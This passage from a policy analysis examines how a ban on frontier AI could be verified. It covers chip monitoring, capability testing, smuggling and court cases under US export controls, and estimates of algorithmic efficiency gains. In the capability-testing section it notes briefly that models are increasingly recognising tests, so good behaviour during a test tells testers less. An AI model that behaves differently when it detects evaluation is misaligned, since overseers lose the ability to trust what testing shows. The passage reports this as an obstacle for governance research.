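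### Monitoring research that needs few chips

Some important advances in AI begin with experiments too small for chip monitoring to detect. According to figures in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, developers worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. That is half of what the sixteen-chip limit allows anyone to own without supervision. Aaron Scher, the paper's author, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

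The paper, published in June 2026, lists 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on research. Eight concern secret projects, twelve would monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five would check how people use monitored chips, and three aim to stop knowledge and capable models from spreading. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, one would have world leaders declare that joining a secret AI project is a serious offence, even under orders.

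Scher ranked the mechanisms by an informal assessment of costs and benefits and did not test them. Rewards for whistleblowers would be among the easiest to introduce. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Lie detectors are much more doubtful, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Automated review of a company's code would need further work to ensure that the reviewing AI saw all the code and judged it correctly.

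Chip monitoring still helps enforce a ban on research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones are worth using. If inspectors review the code of every training run on monitored clusters, they may notice a method that came from forbidden research.

Most of the other mechanisms involve watching people. An inspector looking for a forbidden idea may have to read code, notes and experiment logs. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work computers, and secure offices that ban personal devices. Staff at a few leading companies might accept this as a condition of their jobs. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant researchers, but the widest definition covers tens of millions.

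Screening more people also produces more mistakes. A method that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a hundred would flag about 50 people in a group of 5,000 and 200,000 in a group of 20 million. Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Scher suggests scanning users' requests and AI models' answers for signs of restricted work, because models may soon do much of the research themselves. This would reach even more people, since it would cover everyone who used a monitored model. Many AI companies already scan for prohibited uses, but proving to outside inspectors that they scan everything would be much harder.

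A legal ban would reduce the amount of research that inspectors have to look for. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level. In a field of 5,000 people, that equals the current work of 50 to 500 researchers. The top of that range may be enough to sustain progress, since perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to it today. If AI systems could replace these researchers, a secret project would need only chips, so a hidden data centre would be more dangerous.

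### What a capability ban would need

Without input rules, an authority enforcing a capability ban would need tests that show what a finished model can do. Scher and Thiergart describe three difficulties. Testers must be sure they have the right model, both sides must protect their secrets, and the tests must be effective.

Engineers have made some progress on keeping data secret during checks. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing it to each other. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group. Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break current versions, so the pilot is better evidence that the method works between partners than between rivals.

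The tests themselves have progressed less. No current method can reliably determine the upper limit of what a model can do, and models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour during a test less informative. Barnett and colleagues give outside testing their highest grade for readiness, but that grade means only that testers could start work now.

Tests may be more useful for flagging possible violations. If a treaty froze both training compute and research, models should stop improving, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats an unexplained gain in ability as a sign that someone may have broken a restriction and as grounds for an investigation.

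Officials could also test a model before it is finished. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they can request intermediate versions during an approved training run and order a pause if one shows worrying abilities. This could let them act before a dangerous model exists, but it depends on an input rule that requires the developer to report the run.

A pure capability ban gives nobody a reason to report, so officials would need another way to learn that a model exists. Baker and colleagues point out that checking public products would miss models that a company or government uses only internally. Whistleblowers or intelligence services might reveal some of them. Officials could also search for the chips, but they would need much the same register and inspections as an input rule requires. If a developer needed too few chips to appear in the register, officials would have to rely on informants,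 intelligence or the developer's own publications.

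## Enforcement records: what chip export controls have shown

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls offer the best evidence of what happens when buyers resist, because no other rule aimed at an AI chokepoint has a comparable enforcement record. They are an imperfect guide to a prohibition, since they restrict sales to a few countries while most of the world keeps buying chips. Inspectors must therefore pick out illegal shipments from a very large legal trade.

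### Who had to comply

The first rules covered advanced chips, chip-making machines and supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They defined a controlled chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. These versions had only 10 to 30 per cent less computing performance than the originals, according to Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. DeepSeek used them to train its V3 model. In October 2023 the bureau changed the definition, which ended those sales. It also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from using intermediaries elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly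 Bigger Yard*.

US chip export controls bind anyone, in any country, who exports or resells a controlled chip. They also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those in servers built abroad. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required chip factories and packaging companies to run additional checks on their customers.

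The bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with quotas for each country, that same month. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the companies that sell the chips, objected in *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) that the rule covered "a vast array of mainstream computing products" regardless of cluster size. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

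In January 2026 the government loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell China the H200, a successor to the H100. An exporter could send China at most half as many as it shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory had to test samples first. The bureau expected only about 100 more applications a year, though these could cover a large number of chips. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that President Trump said the United States would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds.

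Eastland reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Because there are so few sellers, a government can reopen a chokepoint as easily as it can close one, and a prohibition meant to last decades would have to survive many changes of policy.

### How many chips got through

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the total for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. They used a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown quantity and calculates a total, which produces a range of totals.

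The main part of the model covers resellers. Reporters had found about 70 sellers in China openly advertising banned Nvidia chips, and the model assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year in total. A second part of the model covers a few cloud companies that buy chips in bulk and divert many of them. Grunewald and Fist give a 20 per cent chance that smugglers used this route as well.

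The estimate depends heavily on how many chips each seller is assumed to sell. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 a year. With 70 sellers, that makes 14,000 chips, a tenth of their median estimate of 140,000. They assume higher sales because reporters have documented single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and may have missed the most professional dealers. That assumption is plausible, but it means that most of the estimate is extrapolation. They also say that their method focuses on how smuggling could succeed and so probably understates the difficulties.

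A search of three Chinese websites, done as a rough check, found 132 listings for banned servers and cards. If each listing had the average stock that some sellers claimed, the total would be about 100,000 chips. Some of the listings were probably fake, so they are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

Smuggling on this scale may be tolerable for an export control. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. The same amount of smuggling would be too much for a prohibition, because even 10,000 linked H100s, the lowest estimate of the number smuggled, could exceed the draft treaty's main limit of 10^24 operations in little more than a day.

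### What prosecutors have documented

Court cases give firmer but smaller numbers. Townhall's *Houston Firm Owner Pleads Guilty as U.S. Seizes $50M* (2025) reports that a Texas company and its owner admitted smuggling offences. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that prosecutors charged a California company owner in October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million.

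The largest case concerns three people associated with the server maker Super Micro. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the alleged scheme generated $2.5 billion in sales and that the defendants diverted servers worth over $510 million to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that they conspired to divert the whole $2.5 billion. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

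The table uses two prices to convert dollar values into approximate numbers of chips. In one order in the California case, 27 servers containing H100s cost about $7.6 million, or $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. A Chinese company reportedly ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each.

| Case | Period | Value | Approximate number of H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
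| Texas company | October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million | 3,200–4,600 | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| California company owner | 2023 to 2024 | $300 million | 6,000–8,600 | Charged in October 2026 |
| Super Micro associates | 2024 to 2025 | $510 million | 10,200–14,600 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty |

Together the three cases would account for about 19,000 to 28,000 chips over roughly three years, or fewer if many were newer, more expensive models. If the courts accept the allegations, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range looks too low, but the cases do not confirm the median. Counting the full $2.5 billion would add 40,000 to 57,000 chips.

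Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reported that prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of the newer B300. US Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

Punishment also comes late. The California defendant allegedly shipped most of the servers in 2023 and 2024 but was not arrested until October 2026. A buyer could have trained several models in the meantime, and convicting the defendant would not recover them.

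### One designer and many intermediaries

Regulators had very few companies to supervise at the top of the supply chain. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 per cent, and all the smuggling evidence they found concerned Nvidia's products. But Nvidia usually sells its chips to companies that build servers, and those companies may sell through several layers of distributors, so the number of actors to supervise grows with each sale.

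| Group | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Designers of the chips in known smuggling cases | 1 | 2025 |
| Sellers in China openly advertising banned chips | About 70 | 2024 |
| Mid-sized cloud companies in four South-East Asian countries | About 40 | 2025 |
| Parties on the main American export blacklist | 3,400 | 2025 |
| US export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia | 6 | 2025 |

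The blacklist covers many goods besides AI chips, and about 1,100 of the parties on it are Chinese. In September 2025 the government extended it to every subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company. The Sun Malaysia's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* cites an analysis suggesting that this could add thousands of companies. Less than two months after the extension, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026.

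The bureau had about $55 million for all export enforcement in 2024, and in May of that year it reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers. One officer handled inspections, investigations and outreach for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the American and Chinese governments also limit what American investigators can do inside China. Grunewald and Fist estimate that three reported smuggling deals earned about $140 million in profit, more than twice the enforcement budget.

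They recommended granting the White House's request to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. They calculated that penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase. This assumes the bureau collects the penalties, which is much easier from an American manufacturer than from a foreign company that took a few days to set up and can be abandoned as quickly.

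Because the bureau has so few officers, it relies on sellers to check their customers, but the law gives sellers little reason to look closely. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, and the bureau is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that unknowingly broke them. The early internet cases in Zittrain's history created the same incentive not to look closely.

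Inspections can fail too. According to the Super Micro indictment, the contractor who later pleaded guilty helped deceive a Commerce Department officer who came to check on servers that had already been diverted to China. An authority enforcing the draft treaty's sixteen-chip limit would need to rely on inspections at far more sites, most of them smaller.

### Bills to track chips

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to prohibited countries. The options include inspections, company statements and remote location checks. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported.

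The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster acknowledged that they put nothing in writing. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where their processors are.

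*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a writer without legal training, quotes the committee's text, which would give the department a year to impose the requirement and let it choose periodic inspections instead of remote checks. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for inspections they expect. The text applies to exports, re-exports and transfers of chips, so it apparently wouldn't cover chips already installed abroad as long as they stay with the same owner in the same place.

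In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the act and two others to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell series. The Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making machines. None of the three was yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

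A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House.

A measure attached to the defence bill can still fail. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got an earlier measure removed. That measure would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones.

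### Renting chips in other countries

For several years, Chinese companies could apparently rent time on advanced chips in other countries without breaking the law, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). They therefore did not need to smuggle chips to use them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, industry analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. 140,000 H100s need about 175 megawatts before cooling, or 6 per cent of that capacity. Much of the Malaysian capacity served other customers or did ordinary computing, but renting may well have given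 Chinese developers more computing power than smuggling did.

The bureau's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that the supplier knows will give a company based in China or certain other countries computing power above a set limit. The limit is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies with American headquarters can report monthly instead.

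This gives many more companies duties. Seven hundred and fifty H100s draw less than 1 megawatt before cooling, so the limit can apply to sites much smaller than the data centres that investigators can find from power records. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns companies that own, operate, finance or supply data centres abroad to check who ultimately owns their customers. Suppliers must treat a data centre's refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

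The limit suits a rule meant to slow Chinese developers at the frontier, but it would not enforce the draft treaty, because 750 H100s running at half their 8-bit speed would perform 10^24 operations in about 16 days. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group, so operators who do not share information may also not know how much a customer rents in total.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not covered, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. That act was still a proposal in November 2026. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on renting, which could give the restrictions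 a stronger legal basis.

The bureau now argues that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice. Companies that relied on its earlier advice can fairly complain that they had no notice, although in future they can check against the number in the rule.

### New designers and new factories

Buyers and suppliers have also looked for alternatives to Nvidia. Much of the apparent competition is not independent, because it could not continue if the existing suppliers refused to serve it.

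Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that Google's chips alone were equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about 14 times Grunewald and Fist's median for a whole year of smuggling. If Google sold these chips to outside data centres, an authority would have another exporter to supervise. But the export rules apply to any chip with the stated performance, whoever designed it, and TSMC remains a chokepoint because it makes chips for Google and Amazon as well as for Nvidia.

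Huawei's Ascend chips have depended on TSMC more than they appear to. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million of the dies (pieces of silicon) that Huawei uses in these chips. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, and about three-quarters of the finished packages work, so these dies were enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. That is five to eight times the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled, though each Ascend is slower than the best banned American chip. TSMC reported a possible violation to the American government, which opened an investigation.

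This case counts against the theory of chokepoints, because TSMC was among the easiest companies in the chain to identify and supervise, yet more chips may have leaked through it than through all the resellers combined. It also supports the theory in one respect, because officials could respond by changing the rules for a few factories. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for those factories to accept orders from designers based in China and other listed countries without prior approval.

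SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, also makes Ascend chips and can continue when TSMC refuses, so it is closer to an independent source. Its expansion still depends partly on foreign suppliers. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, though it cannot sell its most advanced machines there. The Match Act would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines it has already delivered. An earlier, stricter proposal would have forbidden such work. Chinese chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from foreign companies.

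In mid-2025 Grunewald and Fist rated the best banned American chip at two to three times the performance of the best Chinese one. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose training hardware was known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese factories have had more than a year to improve since then, but demand for American hardware was still strong in late 2026. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October, and the smuggling cases involve the B200 and B300, both more advanced than the H200.

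Outside China, a new TSMC plant gives inspectors another site to visit but no new company to regulate. A new manufacturer would add a company, but it would still have to buy lithography machines from ASML to make leading-edge chips. If a factory in China could get replacement machines, spare parts and memory from domestic suppliers, it would no longer depend on ASML, and neither Nvidia nor TSMC could enforce a limit on the factory's customers.

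### Did the controls slow China or pay for substitutes?

Supporters of the controls argue that they slowed China and kept the supply concentrated. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Smuggling suggests that buyers found the legal alternatives inferior. Grunewald and Fist add that the controls had little time to work before DeepSeek's success, because the company had legally bought chips nearly equivalent to the banned ones until October 2023.

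The price of smuggled chips complicates this argument, because a severe shortage should have pushed it far above the normal price. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips did not cost substantially more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. The two orders in the table suggest a markup of about 40 per cent, though their dates and equipment may differ. The controls therefore seem to have raised costs without making chips unobtainable, at least in 2024, when buyers could also rent chips abroad or buy weaker ones legally.

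Critics argue that the controls guaranteed Chinese companies a market for domestic chips and so helped pay for the chips' development. The Chinese government also says the restrictions strengthened its own industry. American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) counters that China admits foreign companies only until it has acquired their technology. On that view, China would have built substitutes anyway, and selling it chips would have helped it in the meantime.

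Both accounts could be partly right, since the controls could slow Chinese developers for several years and also speed up the growth of an independent supplier. An export control might still be worthwhile in that case. An independent supplier would do more damage to a prohibition that depends on the same chokepoint, because the prohibition needs supply to stay concentrated for as long as the danger lasts. Ansari argues that the period of concentrated supply is already shrinking, and may be no longer than the time engineers need to build the missing verification hardware.

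The total number of Chinese AI chips is not enough to establish whether export controls sped up domestic substitution, because it includes chips with dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. Better evidence would be the number of chips made without foreign dies, memory or newly imported machines, and how its growth compares with that of Chinese chips the controls never affected. If both grew equally fast, the controls probably did little to speed up substitution.

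If Chinese developers kept choosing domestic chips for their largest training runs when they could freely buy H200s, that would also show that the domestic chips had become competitive. The H200 licences of 2026 might have tested this, but they came with conditions, and sales stopped within the year. If the prices of smuggled and rented chips rose steeply after the November rule, that would suggest that buyers still had no adequate substitute. Stable prices could mean either that they had found one or that the rule was not working.

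## Measurements of training: how fast the capable population grows

Export controls keep chips from certain buyers, but a buyer who never gets another chip may still be able to train more dangerous models with the chips it already has, because developers find ways every year to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and its pace largely determines how long a limit on chips stays useful. Published estimates range from about threefold a year to about sixtyfold. With a threefold gain, the same ability takes a third of the computation a year later.

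### How researchers measure efficiency

The simplest method is to pick one achievement and track how much computation it takes to repeat it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the leading image-recognition program of 2012. By 2019 a developer could match AlexNet with a forty-fourth of the computation, a halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have given an elevenfold gain.

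The apparent importance of better methods depends on which achievement the researcher picks as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) points out that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early developers could reach it just by using more computation. If the target is hard, better methods appear to account for nearly all of the progress.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single target. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to all of them. It starts from a known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its errors:

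*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, *N* is its number of parameters, and *D* is the amount of text it trains on. *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, and estimated the yearly gains that best fit the data.

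Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text, so savings on the two multiply. For example, if the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the text needed halved every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8. The researchers also found a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is close to a threefold efficiency gain each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

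This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Much of the recent progress has come from later stages, including the training that teaches models to reason step by step.

### Threefold, sixfold or sixtyfold

A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that DeepMind paid for. It puts 179 models on one scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests, and assumes that

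ability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

The parameter *k* measures how much ability increases with extra compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. To find *k*, the researchers compared models within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer built in the same way. Only three families had enough data, and all were versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. These figures imply a gain of about sixfold a year, since exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

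This estimate rests on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. A low *k* produces a high estimate because, if extra compute adds little ability, better methods must explain more of the progress. The full range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. Its author, Aaron Scher, also co-wrote the draft treaty with the sixteen-chip line. Using models from 2023 to 2025 and a combined score from ten tests, he tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several scores. On a weighted average, that amount fell about sixtyfold a year, and the median fall was sixteenfold. After considering other evidence, Scher estimates twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

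The results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The most extreme result compares xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score about a week later with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody invented a method ten times better in that week. His comparison of two models from the Chinese Qwen series is easier to trust. The newer model outperformed the older one after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to about fortyfold a year.

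In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, challenged the analysis. He first attributed the result to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that had used a lot of compute for their ability. He withdrew that claim after Scher repeated the calculation without them and got 44 and 16. His other objections still stand. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also do more computation while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out.

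Shah nevertheless agreed that threefold was too low for what Scher was measuring. Both then forecast how much the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model released in September 2025, would fall within a year. Scher's central forecast was a twentyfold fall, and Shah's was about thirteenfold.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the first author of both earlier papers, gives a best guess of tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The threefold and sixtyfold estimates contradict each other less than they seem to, because the lower one leaves out later training stages and the higher one is the larger of two averages from a method that its own author discounts.

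### The frontier and the cost of catching up

The estimates also measure two different kinds of progress. Progress at the frontier is how much further the best developer could get with better methods and the same hardware. Catching up, which Scher measured, is how quickly others can reach a new level of ability with less compute once someone has reached it.

Unlike pioneers, followers know that the goal is possible, and they can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from, using 3 per cent of the compute.

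The catch-up rate probably overstates how fast the first superintelligence becomes cheaper to build, because while a prohibition works there is no superintelligence to distil. The frontier rate may slightly understate it, since a builder could still learn from the strongest legal models. If a government or company broke the prohibition and built a superintelligence, the higher catch-up rates would apply from that day to everyone who wanted to build another. They also apply to any law that forbids a level of ability that existing models have already reached.

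### From 3,200 chips to sixteen

Suppose, for illustration, that building a superintelligence today would take 10^26 operations and that the builder is willing to spend a year on the run. At half an H100's 8-bit maximum, the speed Scher and colleagues use in their draft treaty, this would take about 3,200 H100s. The treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 unsupervised. The compute needed would have to fall 200-fold, to 5 × 10^23 operations, for 16 chips to finish the run in a year.

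| Gain per year | Basis | Years until 10^24 operations are enough | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | Rosetta Stone, central estimate | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 20 | Scher's overall estimate | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The builder also has to complete the run, so the finished system would appear a year after the date in the last column. The treaty's main limit of 10^24 operations fails slightly earlier than the chip limit. From then on, a run of permitted size could produce a superintelligence, although inspectors would still have to approve the run.

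The coalition could respond by tightening both limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unsupervised shrinks to a third of its size each year. A limit of sixteen chips would fall to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years.

The example's most important assumption is that research continues at its recent pace and that the results reach the owner of the 16 chips. The draft treaty would forbid that research. If the ban slowed the gain to 1.5-fold a year, the owner would wait 13 years. A single discovery could shorten the wait. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues estimates that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Another discovery of that size would reduce the wait to about eight years, possibly with little warning.

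Limits on chips may slow research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that many new methods come from very small experiments. Both could be true if small experiments produce many modest improvements and large experiments produce the few largest ones.

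Another assumption is that a gain measured on large runs also helps on small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The trend gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold when extended to 10^23 operations. The change of design accounts for 72 per cent of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, a few inventions that help more as runs get larger account for much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions.

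The extrapolation is long, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations. It implies a gain of only 2.2-fold a year, so the owner of 16 chips would wait 6.6 years. But this slow rate offers less protection than it might seem to, because a year on 16 chips already provides 5 × 10^23 operations, enough to get the full benefit of the transformer. This owner would miss out only on future inventions that need much larger runs to be useful.

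Nobody knows whether 10^26 is the right starting point either. If a superintelligence required ten times as much compute, the wait would be 2.1 years longer at a threefold yearly rate and about seven months longer at a sixtyfold rate. An error in the starting point therefore changes the date less when the rate is high.

### How many people could afford it

Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of reaching a given ability by a factor of 3.9 each year. At the 2025 price in the draft treaty, 3,200 H100s cost about $100 million. At that rate of decline, the hardware cost would fall to $500,000, the price of 16 H100s, in just under four years.

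The number of newcomers this creates depends on how many organisations have each amount of money to spend. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times as many can afford a project at a tenth of the price. The capable population then grows 3.9-fold a year, doubling about every six months. In the earlier cost model, where the number of newcomers doubled every year, a permit system stayed cheaper than a ban for about four years. At this faster rate, it would stay cheaper for only two years.

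*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that large training runs are difficult engineering projects that need talented researchers. Counting every actor that can afford a training run therefore overstates the capable population, at least until AI systems can do more of the engineering.

### Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds

Critics raised the problem of falling compute requirements soon after governments adopted the first thresholds. In her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the American and European thresholds short-sighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

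The later measurements support Hooker's case against a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. Defenders of thresholds can reply that the number can be updated. Heim, who had published his defence earlier the same year, points out that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold to keep up with better algorithms. He also argues that developers cannot cut compute without weakening their models, but he says this holds for a given architecture and algorithm, and Hooker objects that these keep changing.

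Heim's purpose is to decide which models deserve a closer look, so an outdated threshold is manageable. The regulator examines some of the wrong models until someone corrects the number. A prohibition has less room for error, because a run just below an outdated limit may create the system that the law forbids. Lowering the limit would eventually bring in small developers too. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, the draft treaty's limit would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 operations in 2.6 years to hold ability constant. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in a week, so the limit would no longer separate large developers from small laboratories.

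### Training across several sites

Chip limits also assume that a large training run needs many chips in one place. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. Distributed training lets each site work on its own copy of the model for longer and exchange updates less often. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can waste some computation.

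Barnett notes that both leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on distributed training. Much of the companies' work concerns DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") training. In a 2026 paper on its scaling laws, Charles and colleagues conclude that it "scales reliably and robustly". Douillard and colleagues introduced Decoupled DiLoCo, a version designed for resilience, in April 2026. A company with data centres in several regions has ordinary commercial reasons to want both low-communication training and resilience.

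Among the smaller groups, Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B over the internet, with participants who did not have to trust one another. The model has 72 billion parameters, several times fewer than the largest published models. By the formula above, a model of that size would need to train on about 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to use 10^24 operations, and on about 230 trillion to use 10^26. Even training on a generous 10 trillion tokens would use only about 4 per cent of 10^26 operations. Such projects are therefore much closer to the draft treaty's limit than to a frontier run.

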